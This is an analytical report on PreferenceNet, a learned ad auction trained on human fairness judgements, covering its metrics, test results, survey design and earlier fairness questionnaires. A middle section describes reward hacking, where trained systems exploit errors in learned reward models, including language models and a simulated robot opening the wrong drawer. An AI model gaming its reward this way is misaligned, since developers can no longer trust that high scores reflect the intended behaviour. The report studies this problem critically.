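The entropy is largest when the shares are equal, which for two groups gives 0.693. In the first of the two arrangements at the start of this report, 40% of group one and 60% of group two see ad A, and the entropy is 0.673. In the second, 40% and 50% see it, so the shares are 0.44 and 0.56 and the entropy is 0.687. The number of times an ad is shown makes no difference, so an ad that reaches 1% of each group has the maximum entropy.

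The quota constraint requires the smallest share of each item to exceed a fixed floor, t, so every advertiser must have some chance of winning each slot. The smallest share is 0.4 in the first arrangement and 0.5 in the second, where the two ads always split the filled slots equally. The paper doesn't give t either, but two auctions with ten advertisers passed the test in every case. The smallest of ten shares can't exceed 0.1, so t must have been below 0.1 if it was the same throughout.

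All three formulas rate the second arrangement as fairer, but they can give conflicting results. Suppose one advertiser wins 99% of every group's slots and another wins 1%. Every user has the same chances, so total variation fairness and entropy are perfect, but the smallest share is only 0.01. Only the quota constraint protects low bidders.

Preference classification accuracy is the share of an auction's test allocations labelled as meeting the desired constraint. Despite its name, it measures the auction's compliance, not the scorer's accuracy. If the constraint has a formula, Peri and colleagues label each allocation by calculating the formula's value and comparing it with a threshold. Otherwise, they give each allocation the label of the most similar allocation whose label is known.

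These nearest-neighbour labels are reasonable if a similar allocation is available. An allocation for two advertisers and two users has only four probabilities, so 80,000 examples cover the possibilities densely, but one for ten advertisers and five users has fifty, and the nearest example may be quite different. Either method treats an allocation that narrowly fails the same as one that fails badly.

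The measure also affects which auction Peri and colleagues report. They save versions of the network during training and choose the one with the best combined score, weighted 45% on preference classification accuracy, 45% on low regret and 10% on revenue. In the synthetic tests, they calculate this accuracy from the true formula, so the formula helps select the reported version even though PreferenceNet is trained only on the labels. A designer without a formula could not select a version in this way.

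### Results of the synthetic tests

The comparison is with a version of RegretNet that has the fairness formula in its loss. In a unit-demand auction each bidder can win at most one item on average, while in an additive auction a bidder can win several and values them at the sum of their separate values. These are the percentages for preference classification accuracy, with the number of advertisers first and the number of items (users' slots) second:

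| Auction | Total variation, formula | Total variation, labels | Entropy, formula | Entropy, labels | Quota, formula | Quota, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 unit-demand | 100 | 100 | 86.4 | 69.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 2×4 unit-demand | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 94.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 4×2 unit-demand | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94.5 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 4×4 unit-demand | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | 67.4 | 100 | 100 |
| 2×2 additive | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 75.1 | 100 |
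| 2×4 additive | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 36.0 | 100 |
| 4×2 additive | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4×4 additive | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 96.1 | 0 | 0 |

PreferenceNet does almost perfectly on total variation fairness, but the test may have been easy. A neural network is unlikely to give all users identical chances, so the threshold for passing presumably allows some difference. The revenue suggests it allows a good deal. In the 2×2 additive auction, both networks earned 0.87. Kuo and colleagues' auction, trained on similar synthetic bids, earned 0.865 with no constraint and 0.830 when identical chances were required. Peri and colleagues' tables don't include an auction trained without a fairness term, so an ordinary RegretNet might have passed too.

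Training on labels works less well than training with the formula, most clearly for entropy. In the 4×4 unit-demand auction, only 67.4% of PreferenceNet's allocations complied, compared with 100% for the network that had the formula. The two networks had almost the same revenue and regret, so PreferenceNet's lower compliance gave it no real advantage on either.

PreferenceNet appears to meet quotas better than the network trained with the formula in three auctions, but its revenue was lower in the 2×2 additive auction (0.60 instead of 0.73) and the 2×4 (1.39 instead of 1.76). In the third, the 4×2 unit-demand auction, its average regret was 0.819, compared with 0.026 for the network with the formula. A regret of 0.819 is large when payments averaged 5.03. It would give bidders good reason to lie, and the 100% compliance might not hold because it assumes truthful bids. These results probably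 reflect how heavily each network's loss weights the quota, so they don't show that examples convey the rule better than the formula does.

Even the smaller regret figures may be too low, because the program's search for profitable lies can miss the best one. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested several networks of this kind, though not PreferenceNet. RegretFormer's measured regret rose from 0.005 to 0.144 when the search used another network's settings. RegretNet's own search settings were much more thorough, and neither of the two alternative settings found more regret in it.

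Both networks failed almost completely on quotas in the 4×2 and 4×4 additive auctions. The labels can't be the cause, because the network that had the formula failed too. A more likely cause is that selling each item to its highest bidders earns the most revenue, and the soft constraint was too weak to make the auction reserve a share for everyone else.

Peri and colleagues also tried a stronger version, in which the weight on fairness grows during training. With the formula, compliance in the 4×2 additive auction rose to 100%, but revenue fell from 1.30 to 0.34. PreferenceNet also reached 100%, but its revenue fell from 1.31 to 0.18. Both still failed in the 4×4 additive auction. For total variation fairness, PreferenceNet with the growing weight had 100% compliance, no regret and no revenue in the 4×4 additive auction. An auction that ignored all bids and charged nothing could do the same.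 Peri and colleagues suggest that designers shouldn't enforce a learned preference this strictly.

### Noise, disagreement and size

People make mistakes, so Peri and colleagues also trained PreferenceNet on labels with deliberate errors. They based the pattern of errors on one of their surveys and flipped more than a quarter of the labels, mostly those of borderline allocations. They tested 2×2 auctions only:

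| Constraint | Unit-demand, clean labels | Unit-demand, noisy labels | Additive, clean labels | Additive, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation fairness | 100 | 92.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Entropy | 69.6 | 49.6 | 99.5 | 77.8 |
| Quota | 100 | 98.0 | 100 | 6.7 |

The PreferenceNet paper concludes that the method is robust to noise in most cases. That seems too generous, since compliance fell by at least 20 percentage points in three of the six cases. On the additive quota, compliance fell from 100% to 6.7% while revenue rose from 0.60 to 0.92. The noisy labels seem to have weakened the reward for fairness so much that it no longer made up for the revenue lost by complying.

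To simulate disagreement between people, Peri and colleagues divided the training allocations into three sets and labelled each set with a different formula. In unit-demand auctions this worked well, and at least 93% of allocations met each definition whatever the mixture. In additive auctions the results were erratic:

| Share of labels from each formula (additive auctions) | Total variation | Entropy | Quota |
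|---|---|---|---|
| 50% total variation, 25% entropy, 25% quota | 61.7 | 87.5 | 94.2 |
| 25% total variation, 50% entropy, 25% quota | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 |
| 25% total variation, 25% entropy, 50% quota | 15.0 | 15.3 | 18.0 |
| One third each | 59.4 | 75.7 | 57.5 |

Only 18% of allocations met the quota when half the labels came from the quota formula, but at least 94% met it when a quarter did. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of labels has no clear relationship to what the auction learns. This is a serious drawback if the labels come from a divided public. In these tests, the auction reflected neither the majority view nor a compromise weighted by the number of people on each side, either of which people might expect.

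PreferenceNet did better at meeting the constraints when the two bidders were unequal. With one advertiser's values typically eight times the other's, 96.2% of its allocations met the entropy constraint, compared with 72.9% for RegretNet with the formula. All of its allocations met the quota, compared with 17.1% of RegretNet's, but PreferenceNet's revenue was 35% lower.

Results varied more in larger auctions. With five advertisers and ten items, PreferenceNet's compliance was at least 98% on everything except the quota in the additive auction. With ten advertisers and five items, its compliance fell to 49.8% for total variation fairness in the additive auction and to 0% for entropy in the unit-demand auction, while the network that had the formula reached 100% in both. All the networks failed the quotas in the additive auctions. In the unit-demand auctions, PreferenceNet met the quotas every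 time, but its regret was about 2.5. With ten advertisers, the network that had the formula did no better.

Peri and colleagues also warn that PreferenceNet tends to learn the simplest rule. They demonstrate this with preferences that have several separate bands of acceptable scores. Suppose people think an ad for a hair product should reach either both groups equally or only the group it is made for, and dislike anything in between. PreferenceNet might learn to show the ad equally and ignore the other option. This needn't be unfair, but it could reduce revenue needlessly. It is also hard to keep the auction's allocations within a narrow band, so some may fall in the range that people dislike.

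The same tendency may explain why most of the mixtures satisfied entropy better than the quota. It also means that an auction trained on people's answers could end up resembling a simple formula even if those people didn't have that formula in mind.

### Exploiting the scorer's errors

More generally, the auction may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Suppose the scorer classifies 99% of random allocations correctly and labels the other 1% fair when they are unfair. If fairness reduces revenue, some of those mislabelled allocations will earn more than any fair one and still receive the full fairness reward. They therefore give the smallest loss, so training moves the auction towards them, however rare they were among the random examples.

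*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a learned score that predicts judgements well on the examples people labelled may not do so on the different distribution of examples that training against it produces. Developers of language models often face this problem because they use reward models, networks that learn from human comparisons and then score a model's answers during training. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

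Ordinary accuracy checks can miss such errors. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scored camera images. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When they rewarded it for completing the task instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6.

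Before training, the reward model had looked accurate because a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But about five in six failures were easy to recognize because the robot had barely moved anything. A success outscored a failure where the robot opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Luo and colleagues explain that training makes an outcome more common if it scores better than the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored much better than doing nothing, so both it and success became more common. They used this rule to predict which version of a block-stacking task would go wrong, and in that version the wrong stack rose from 20% of attempts to 69%.

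A scorer trained on random allocations could have the same weakness. Many random allocations may be obviously unfair, so the scorer could have high overall accuracy and still misjudge the profitable, borderline allocations that an auction is likely to produce.

In some of PreferenceNet's results, the auctions may be exploiting the learned scorer. When Peri and colleagues increased the weight on the learned score, compliance with the entropy constraint fell from 94.5% to 81.7% in the 4×2 unit-demand auction and from 96.1% to 71.9% in the 4×4 additive one. Increasing the weight on the formula instead left compliance at 100% in both. But compliance rose in some other auctions, and the tables don't give the scorer's ratings, so unstable training could also explain the drops.

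### How much retraining helps

The usual remedy is to collect fresh judgements on the outputs that training produces and retrain the reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with small language models over four rounds, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. In the first round, training for too long drove the larger model's ratings below zero even as the small reward model's scores stayed high. Retraining on new labels shrank the gap, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

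Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they kept the labels from every round and restarted the language model from its original state each time. Models that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover once they had exploited the reward model. PreferenceNet also keeps its old labels, but it continues training the same auction instead of restarting it.

The bigger difference is that Wolf and colleagues' new labels came from an independent judge, while PreferenceNet's come from the scorer that needs correcting. Experiments in which language models assess their own answers show what can go wrong. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model solve each mathematics problem many times and rewarded answers that matched its most common one. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on the correct answers. On the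 hardest set, however, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. By then it was giving nearly the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees agreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that rewards of this kind eventually failed for most of the models and subjects it tested.

PreferenceNet should be less prone to collapse, because the scorer's training set keeps its 80,000 original labels. But these labels can correct the scorer only where the labelled allocations resemble the auction's, and retraining was meant to handle allocations that differ from the labelled ones.

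Some remedies need less human labelling than asking people about everything. Shafayat and colleagues kept training stable by taking all the labels from the original model instead of the changing one. They also found that they could tell when to stop by holding back just 1% of the problems, with their correct answers. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), removing a model's wrong labels prevented the collapse, which suggests that the errors caused it. Obtaining correct labels for a well-chosen 20% of problems recovered much of the lost performance. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for poor answers that a reward model rated highly and added them to its training data, which made the reward model harder to exploit.

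An auction designer could combine these ideas by asking people about the allocations that the scorer rates highly and that also earn the most. If n were 10, checking a fifth of each batch of 5,000 would take 10,000 comparisons instead of 50,000. That is still a lot every five epochs, though a designer could check less often. Nobody has yet shown that this would work for auctions, but it would give the scorer new information.

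Designers who accept a formula for fairness can avoid this expense. In *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) built a learned auction for airport slots that can reward fairness between airlines during training. They measure fairness with the Jain index, which is the square of the airlines' total gain, divided by the number of airlines times the sum of their squared gains. Two airlines that gain 1 and 3 score 16/(2 × 10) = 0.8, and equal gains score 1. This formula has no labelling errors to exploit, but it also gives a perfect score to an auction that leaves every airline with the same tiny gain.

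## What the PreferenceNet surveys show about total variation fairness

In the synthetic tests, Peri and colleagues knew the formula behind the labels. No such formula exists for real people, so they ran two surveys. One gave participants a definition of fairness and asked them to apply it. The other asked participants which of two ad placements was fairer, without defining fairness, and their answers supplied the labels for an auction. Peri and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are most similar to total variation fairness and entropy, but the surveys don't establish this.

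Both surveys recruited English speakers in the United States through Cint, a crowdsourcing platform. Each paid $1.92 on completion, however long the participant took.

### Applying a definition

The definition survey had 140 participants. They learned a simplified version of total variation fairness, in which a placement is fair if both groups see the ads "at similar rates". They also saw an example of a fair ad, shown to 45% of one group and 55% of the other, and an unfair one, shown to 25% and 75%. After eight questions about a single ad, each participant judged 30 placements of two ads as fair or not. These placements came from a bank of 64 random scenarios, so an average of about 66 people judged each one.

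Peri and colleagues gave every scenario a total variation score and compared the scores with people's answers. The answers switched between "fair" and "not fair" at a score of about 0.7, and people disagreed most near that boundary. One would expect this if people easily recognise very even and very uneven placements but struggle with those in between.

The paper doesn't define the scale, so it is unclear what a score of 0.7 means. The score is unlikely to be the sum of the gaps between the two groups. Every percentage in the questions was between 30 and 70, so the gaps for two ads can add up to at most 0.8, and random scenarios would rarely reach 0.7. Almost every placement would then count as fair, but Peri and colleagues' graph has easy examples on both sides of the boundary. Higher scores also seem to mean fairer placements, since an allocation gets a negative label if it scores lower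 than most of its rivals.

The score might be 1 minus the combined gap or 1 minus the average gap. A borderline placement would give two ads 42.5% and 57.5% under the first definition, and 35% and 65% under the second. The second allows twice the difference between the ads, so a designer would need to know which definition is right before using this survey to set the permitted distance.

The boundary may also depend on the examples. Participants had just learned that a gap of 10 points is fair and a gap of 50 is not, and no ad in the questions had a gap above 40. They were mostly deciding where between 10 and 50 points a gap stops being "similar". Because the survey supplied the definition, a "yes" meant only that the placement fitted it, so the answers show how people apply total variation fairness but not whether they agree with it.

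The published protocol also contains an error. Before the questions about two ads, it gives one example labelled "fair" and one labelled "not fair", but in both, each company's ad goes to 30% of one group and 70% of the other. This is probably a misprint, so we can't tell what participants were taught. If the fair example should have read 30/70 for one ad and 70/30 for the other, participants learned that opposite skews cancel out. Under the version of total variation fairness that Peri and colleagues use, that placement is as unfair as any in the survey. If participants saw the examples as printed, they were told that the same placement was both fair and unfair, which can only have added to their disagreement.

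### The noise model

The noisy-label tests described earlier needed a realistic pattern of mistakes, and Peri and colleagues took it from this survey. They used a probit model, in which the chance of a mistake depends on how far an allocation's score is from the boundary. If x is the score and σ the standard deviation, the distance is

z = |x − 0.7| / σ.

The model converts z into a probability with Φ(z), the share of a bell curve that lies below z. Φ(z) is 0.5 when z is 0 and approaches 1 as z grows. Peri and colleagues added a floor of 15% because mistakes in the survey persisted far from the boundary, where a plain probit model implies they disappear.

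The paper gives the chance of a wrong label as the smaller of 1.05 × Φ(z) and 0.15. That can't be the formula they used. Φ(z) is never below 0.5, so the first number is always at least 0.525 and the smaller of the two is always 0.15. Mistakes would be equally common everywhere, which contradicts their own description. A formula that does fit the description is

chance of a wrong label = the larger of 1 − 1.05 × Φ(z) and 0.15.

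At the boundary, this gives a 47.5% chance that a label is flipped. The chance falls to 27% half a standard deviation away and stays at 15% from about 0.9 standard deviations outwards. If the scores follow a bell curve centred on the boundary, the average is 25%, which matches the share of labels that Peri and colleagues say they flipped.

The PreferenceNet paper reports that the model closely matches the survey, with an R² of 0.972 (1 would be a perfect match). This figure comes from a Q–Q plot, which sorts both sets of values before comparing them, so it shows that the model produces about the right spread of noise, but not that the noise occurs at the right scores.

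A floor of 15% is high for easy questions. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, hardly anyone changed their answer on clear-cut pairs. Some participants in the ad survey may have been careless. The median time was 6 minutes for 38 questions, two attention checks, the instructions and a written answer, which leaves less than ten seconds per question. Others may have read "similar" more strictly than most people, or thought that opposite skews cancel out.

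The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because participants didn't answer the same question repeatedly. The noise model treats all of them as random error. Careless mistakes tend to cancel out when many people answer, but adding more people won't remove the disagreement that comes from a minority with a stricter standard.

### Choosing without a definition

The comparison survey gave its 345 participants no definition of fairness. Each participant first answered eight questions comparing single ads, then chose the fairer of two placements of two ads each, 30 times. The survey produced 10,350 of these two-ad answers, which are the kind used for training. Each two-ad question contained eight percentages, and the median participant finished the whole survey in 7 minutes.

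The questions contained almost nothing but those percentages. They left out who the groups were, what the companies were advertising, and whether the groups differed in need, interest or qualification. Total variation fairness permits different treatment in proportion to how different two users are. Curry, who co-wrote both ProportionNet and PreferenceNet, specifies in the lecture slides *Advances in Deep Learning for Auction Design* (2021) that the distance between users should reflect relevant differences and ignore protected attributes. The survey included no relevant differences, so participants couldn't take them into account. At most, it tested the special case in which all users are alike and no difference in treatment is permitted.

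The survey questions were also about groups, while total variation fairness is a rule about individuals. Suppose an ad reaches 40% of each group, but within each group half the members have an 80% chance of seeing it and the other half, who are just as qualified, have no chance. This placement satisfies demographic parity because the groups' rates are equal, but it violates total variation fairness. Participants who saw only "40% and 40%" couldn't have objected to the difference within the groups, even if they cared about it.

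With so little information, many people seem to have looked for evenness. Both surveys ended with a question about how participants had made their decisions. One participant treated 50/50 as the fairest result and added up how far the percentages were from it. Another used subtraction and chose the option with "the least amount of difference". Others couldn't state a rule, including one who wrote "I just clicked on what I thought was fair".

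The two arithmetical rules can conflict. Suppose one ad reaches 40% of each group, and another reaches 45% of one group and 55% of the other. The gap between groups is 0 points for the first ad and 10 for the second, so the first is fairer by subtraction and by total variation fairness. But the first ad's percentages are a total of 20 points away from 50/50, compared with 10 for the second, so the participant who started from 50/50 would choose the second.

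This conflict disappears if each ad's two percentages always add up to 100. They do in every example in the protocol, and participants could easily have read "45% and 55%" as the make-up of the ad's audience instead of the share of each group that saw it. The protocol describes the percentages in the questions only as random numbers between 30 and 70, so it isn't clear whether those also added up to 100.

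The ambiguity also affects training. If each user has one advertising slot, a group's chances of seeing the different ads can't add up to more than 100%. The protocol's example shows each of two ads to 70% of the same group, which adds up to 140%. The paper doesn't explain how Peri and colleagues converted such placements into allocations that an auction could produce.

### What the distances compare

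Peri and colleagues turned the answers into group labels and trained two auctions on them, one unit-demand and one additive, each with two advertisers and two users. Both auctions reached 100% preference classification accuracy with low regret (0.016 and 0.005), and Peri and colleagues conclude that PreferenceNet captures human preferences perfectly.

That claim is too strong, because the 100% relies on labels taken from the most similar allocations that people had judged. Those allocations contained only percentages between 30 and 70, whereas an auction designed to raise revenue will often give a slot to one advertiser with a probability near 100%. A better test would be to show the finished auction's allocations to new participants and ask what they think, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

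To find out which formula the human preferences resembled, Peri and colleagues fed the same 20,000 random sets of bids to four auctions. One was the auction trained on the survey, and the others enforced total variation fairness, entropy and the quota. They then measured the average distance between the allocations that each pair of auctions produced:

| Auctions compared | Unit-demand | Additive |
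|---|---|---|
| Human and total variation | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Human and entropy | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Human and quota | 0.009 | 0.032 |
| Total variation and entropy | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Total variation and quota | 0.011 | 0.033 |
| Entropy and quota | 0.010 | 0.032 |

The human-trained auction is closer to both total variation fairness and entropy than to the quota. Of the two, entropy is slightly closer in the unit-demand auction, and they are equally close in the additive one. In both cases the total variation and entropy auctions are closer to each other than the human-trained auction is to either. The paper doesn't report how far apart two auctions trained separately on the same labels would be, so a difference of 0.001 may only reflect variation between training runs.

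A more serious problem is that the comparison doesn't include an auction trained without a fairness term. If training on fairness labels barely changes an auction, the result will resemble any other auction whose constraint has little effect, whatever people think about fairness.

This seems to have happened in the additive auction, where the human-trained version earned 0.87, the same as the total variation versions and about what Kuo and colleagues earned in a similar auction with no constraint. The fairness constraint therefore did not visibly reduce revenue. Peri and colleagues' two quota auctions earned at least 16% less, so the quota clearly did change the outcome. The table may show only that the constraint changed one auction, while the other three behaved much like an ordinary revenue-maximizing auction. Adding an unconstrained auction to the table would settle this. If it were also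 about 0.002 from the human-trained auction, the resemblance to total variation fairness would not be evidence about people's views.

The small numbers aren't reassuring on their own either. Peri and colleagues describe them as average L2 distances, which normally means straight-line distances. A distance of 0.032 would then arise if all four probabilities differed by 1.6 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a revenue loss of 16% or more. If the figures are instead averages of squared differences, 0.032 corresponds to a typical difference of about 18 points, which is more plausible, and 0.002 corresponds to between 4 and 5 points.

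Peri and colleagues suggest that PreferenceNet's bias towards simple rules may explain the result, because they observe that auctions trained on mixed labels mostly satisfied entropy and total variation fairness better than the quota. Their figures support this for entropy, but not really for total variation fairness, which had higher compliance than the quota in only three of the eight mixtures. Still, if the network is biased towards some formulas regardless of its labels, its behaviour is poor evidence of what the people who supplied the labels believe.

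Peri and colleagues could have tested this more directly. For each of the 10,350 answers, they could have calculated which placement was fairer under each formula, then counted how often people chose that placement. This comparison needs no auction or neural network, but the paper doesn't report it.

### Two questions that would separate the rules

Even that count would be hard to interpret if the formulas mostly agreed on random questions. Choosing questions on which they disagree is more efficient.

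Suppose the survey had asked people to choose between these two placements:

- Ad A at 40/60 and ad B at 60/40
- Both ads at 45/55

The gaps add up to 40 points in the first placement and 20 in the second, so the second is fairer by total variation fairness. But some people may care more about each group's total exposure. In the first placement the two groups see the same amount of advertising, because the percentages add up to 100 for each. In the second they add up to 90 for one group and 110 for the other. Someone who wants equal total exposure should therefore choose the first. (This uses the sum of the gaps, as Peri and colleagues do. If total variation fairness instead means the largest gap for any set of ads, the two placements tie at 20 points.)

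Now suppose the choice is between these:

- Ad A at 50/50 and ad B at 35/65
- Both ads at 41/59

Here the gaps add up to 30 points in the first placement and 36 in the second, so the first is fairer by total variation fairness. But someone might prefer a rule that protects the group furthest behind on any ad. That rule favours the second placement, where the lowest percentage is 41, compared with 35 in the first. The second also has the higher total entropy. Entropy falls increasingly fast as an ad becomes more uneven, so one badly skewed ad lowers the total more than two moderately skewed ones.

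Four simple rules therefore give three different patterns of answers:

| Rule | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of gaps (total variation) | Both at 45/55 | 50/50 and 35/65 |
| Most equal total exposure | 40/60 and 60/40 | 50/50 and 35/65 |
| Highest lowest percentage | Both at 45/55 | Both at 41/59 |
| Highest entropy | Both at 45/55 | Both at 41/59 |

The second question separates total variation fairness from entropy, which the distances between auctions couldn't do. If all 345 participants had answered both questions, the margin of error on each would have been about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a 60–40 majority. Every pair of percentages adds up to 100, so if the two ads appear equally often, the answers wouldn't depend on whether people read the percentages as shares of each group or as the make-up of the audience.

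These questions still leave out relevant differences between users. To test those, a survey could ask about an ad for a nursing job when 60% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified nurses. One option shows the ad to every nurse and nobody else, so it reaches 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. The other gives everyone a 45% chance of seeing it. If the distance between a nurse and a non-nurse is 1, both options satisfy total variation fairness, because the formula limits differences in treatment but doesn't require any. If most people thought it unfair to give nurses no better chance than anyone else, total variation fairness couldn't express their view.

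### People who cannot state a rule

Peri and colleagues sort participants' written explanations into two kinds. Some participants described something close to a formula, while others had only vague preferences that they couldn't put into words. A designer who asked the public to propose a fairness rule would hear mainly from people who can state one, but comparisons let everyone else take part in the design. This is the paper's case for learning from comparisons, and it doesn't depend on whether people agree with total variation fairness.

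The best argument for the method, and a reasonable one, is that people often judge particular cases well without being able to explain how. The participant who "went with what looked more even" probably had a view worth counting.

But there is little evidence for it. The paper quotes three answers of each kind, chosen from the first 100 responses in each category, and doesn't report how common each kind was. It also doesn't check whether the people who couldn't explain their choices made them consistently. Someone who "just clicked" may have had a real but unspoken standard, or may have been hurrying to finish. Repeating a few questions within the survey would help tell the two apart.

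Comparing the participants who stated a rule with those who didn't would also be useful. If both groups chose the same placements, a designer could write that rule down and avoid the errors of a learned scorer. The case for learning would be much stronger if those without a stated rule chose consistently but differently, because a formula taken from the more articulate participants would not reflect their preferences.

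Broader participation also brings risks. Peri and colleagues warn that people are biased and that a malicious participant could try to distort the results. They suggest that larger samples can generally reduce both problems. A larger sample dilutes one person's influence, unless the attacker can submit many responses, but it doesn't correct a bias that most participants share.

Peri and colleagues also want stakeholders to check the learned model repeatedly, and Curry leaves the choice of a definition of fairness to the auctioneer and the people the system affects. The 345 participants were members of the public with no known connection to either group in the questions. For a real housing or job advertising system, the people who might miss the ads would need to take part and to know what the ads were for.

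## Questionnaires on dividing fruit and comparing incomes

The people who judged the PreferenceNet ads saw percentages but were not told what the companies were selling or who the groups were. Economists had begun asking people about fairness decades earlier, and some kept the numbers fixed while changing the story that went with them. This tests whether a formula that uses only the numbers can match what people regard as fair.

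### Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked 163 young people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith. Both want the fruit only for a nutrient called vitamin F. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. They can't trade afterwards.

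Avocados are useless to Jones, so suppose Smith gets them all. If Jones gets g grapefruit, Jones receives 100g milligrams and Smith receives 1,200 − 50g. Theories of justice that compare people's utilities (numbers for how well off each person is) can treat the milligrams as utilities, and they disagree about g:

- Utilitarianism maximises the total, 1,200 + 50g. This grows with every grapefruit that Jones gets, so Jones gets all 12.
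- Maximin makes the worse-off person as well off as possible. This happens at g = 8, when both get 800 milligrams.
- Nash's bargaining rule maximises the product of what the two people gain compared with having no agreement. If they would otherwise get nothing, the product is 100g × (1,200 − 50g), which is largest at g = 12. If they would otherwise split all the fruit equally and get 600 milligrams each, it is (100g − 600) × (600 − 50g), which is largest at g = 9.
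- A market that starts from an equal split lets Jones swap six avocados for Smith's six grapefruit, so Jones ends up with all 12.

Respondents chose from a list of five divisions, and 82% chose the one that gives both people 800 milligrams.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then reduced what Smith's body gets from each fruit to 20 milligrams. Maximin now gives Jones only 4 grapefruit, so that both get 400 milligrams. All the other rules they considered give the same division as before, which leaves Smith to bear the loss. Again 82% chose the maximin division, this time out of 146 people. But when Smith got only 9.1 milligrams per fruit, maximin left Jones with 2 grapefruit, and 38% of 52 people chose that. Another 27% gave Jones 6 grapefruit, and 17% split all the fruit equally. People were willing to compensate Smith for a poor metabolism, but many of them would not do so if Jones had to give up too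 much.

### The same numbers as tastes and beliefs

In another version, the numbers describe tastes. Jones will pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In a third version they describe beliefs. Jones believes that a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of the vitamin and an avocado none, Smith believes that each contains 50, and nobody knows the truth. Different people answered each version:

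| Jones's share (Smith gets the rest) | Utility of Jones and Smith | Rules that recommend it | Needs, % | Tastes, % | Beliefs, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600, 600 | Equal split | 8 | 9 | 34 |
| 6 grapefruit | 600, 900 | Bargaining over only the fruit that both can use | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 grapefruit | 800, 800 | Maximin | 82 | 28 | 51 |
| 9 grapefruit | 900, 750 | Bargaining from an equal split | 8 | 24 | 4 |
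| 12 grapefruit | 1,200, 600 | Utilitarianism, Nash bargaining from nothing, market from an equal split | 2 | 35 | 7 |

The gap between answers about needs and answers about tastes widened when Smith's figure fell from 50 to 20. When the question was about needs, 82% of respondents compensated Smith by choosing the division that equalised the vitamins. When it was about tastes, only 6% chose that division, and 47% gave Jones every grapefruit.

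This is a problem for any welfarist rule, meaning one that depends only on utilities. Such a rule must divide the fruit the same way whether the numbers represent needs or tastes. The maximin division therefore matches the choice of 82% of people for needs and 28% for tastes, while the utilitarian division matches the choice of 2% and 35%, respectively.

A designer could label the numbers as needs or tastes and apply a different rule to each. Yaari and Bar-Hillel reply that real claims rarely fit just one label. They borrow the example of a sculptor who requires very expensive materials, a requirement that could be seen as a need, a taste or a matter of productivity.

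Even when a problem is about needs, people's choices can depend on more than the utilities. In a further problem, Jones needs vitamin F, found only in grapefruit, and also needs some vitamin G, found only in avocados, to absorb it. Smith needs only vitamin G. Yaari and Bar-Hillel chose the quantities so that Jones and Smith could reach the same pairs of utilities as in the original problem. But the share of people who chose 800 each fell from 82% to 37%, and the share who chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith rose from 2% to 38%. (One of the five options was missing by mistake, but only 8% had chosen it originally.) One possible reason is that the unequal outcome now gives each person six avocados, the only fruit both need. A formula based only on utilities can't take that equal split into account.

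Yaari and Bar-Hillel also asked how to divide a $1,000 inheritance between two brothers who disagree about its value and don't speak to each other. Reuben is convinced that the estate is worth $1,200, and Simeon is convinced that it is worth $800. If Reuben gets $600 and Simeon gets $400, each receives what he thinks is half. The alternative is to give each brother $500. The 62 respondents were almost evenly divided, with 52% choosing the equal split.

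### Moral judgements as evidence

To explain why such answers bear on justice, Yaari and Bar-Hillel describe the study of justice as a cycle. Theorists write down axioms, check that some rule satisfies them, work out which rules do, and examine what those rules recommend in particular cases. If a recommendation is untenable, they revise the axioms and begin again. When no further revision would be an improvement, they have reached what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

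Yaari and Bar-Hillel considered a recommendation untenable if it clearly conflicted with people's moral judgements, which they treated as the equivalent of observations in testing other theories. They counted only the judgements that disinterested people make dispassionately and on reflection. They accepted that a good enough theory might eventually overrule some of these judgements, but thought that the study of justice was still very far from having one.

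Theorists using Rawls's method have traditionally relied on their own intuitions. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, accept that majority support doesn't make a view of justice right, but they want theorists to consider other people's judgements too. A white, male professor with an income in the top tenth may have badly biased intuitions, and a survey is one way to notice the bias.

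It is less clear that these answers were considered judgements. Most of the respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University, who found the question at the end of their entrance exam and had five minutes to answer it. The list also gave the amount of vitamins each person would receive, so a matching pair such as 800 and 800 stood out. The matching numbers can't fully explain the answers, because only 37% chose the same pair in the problem with two vitamins.

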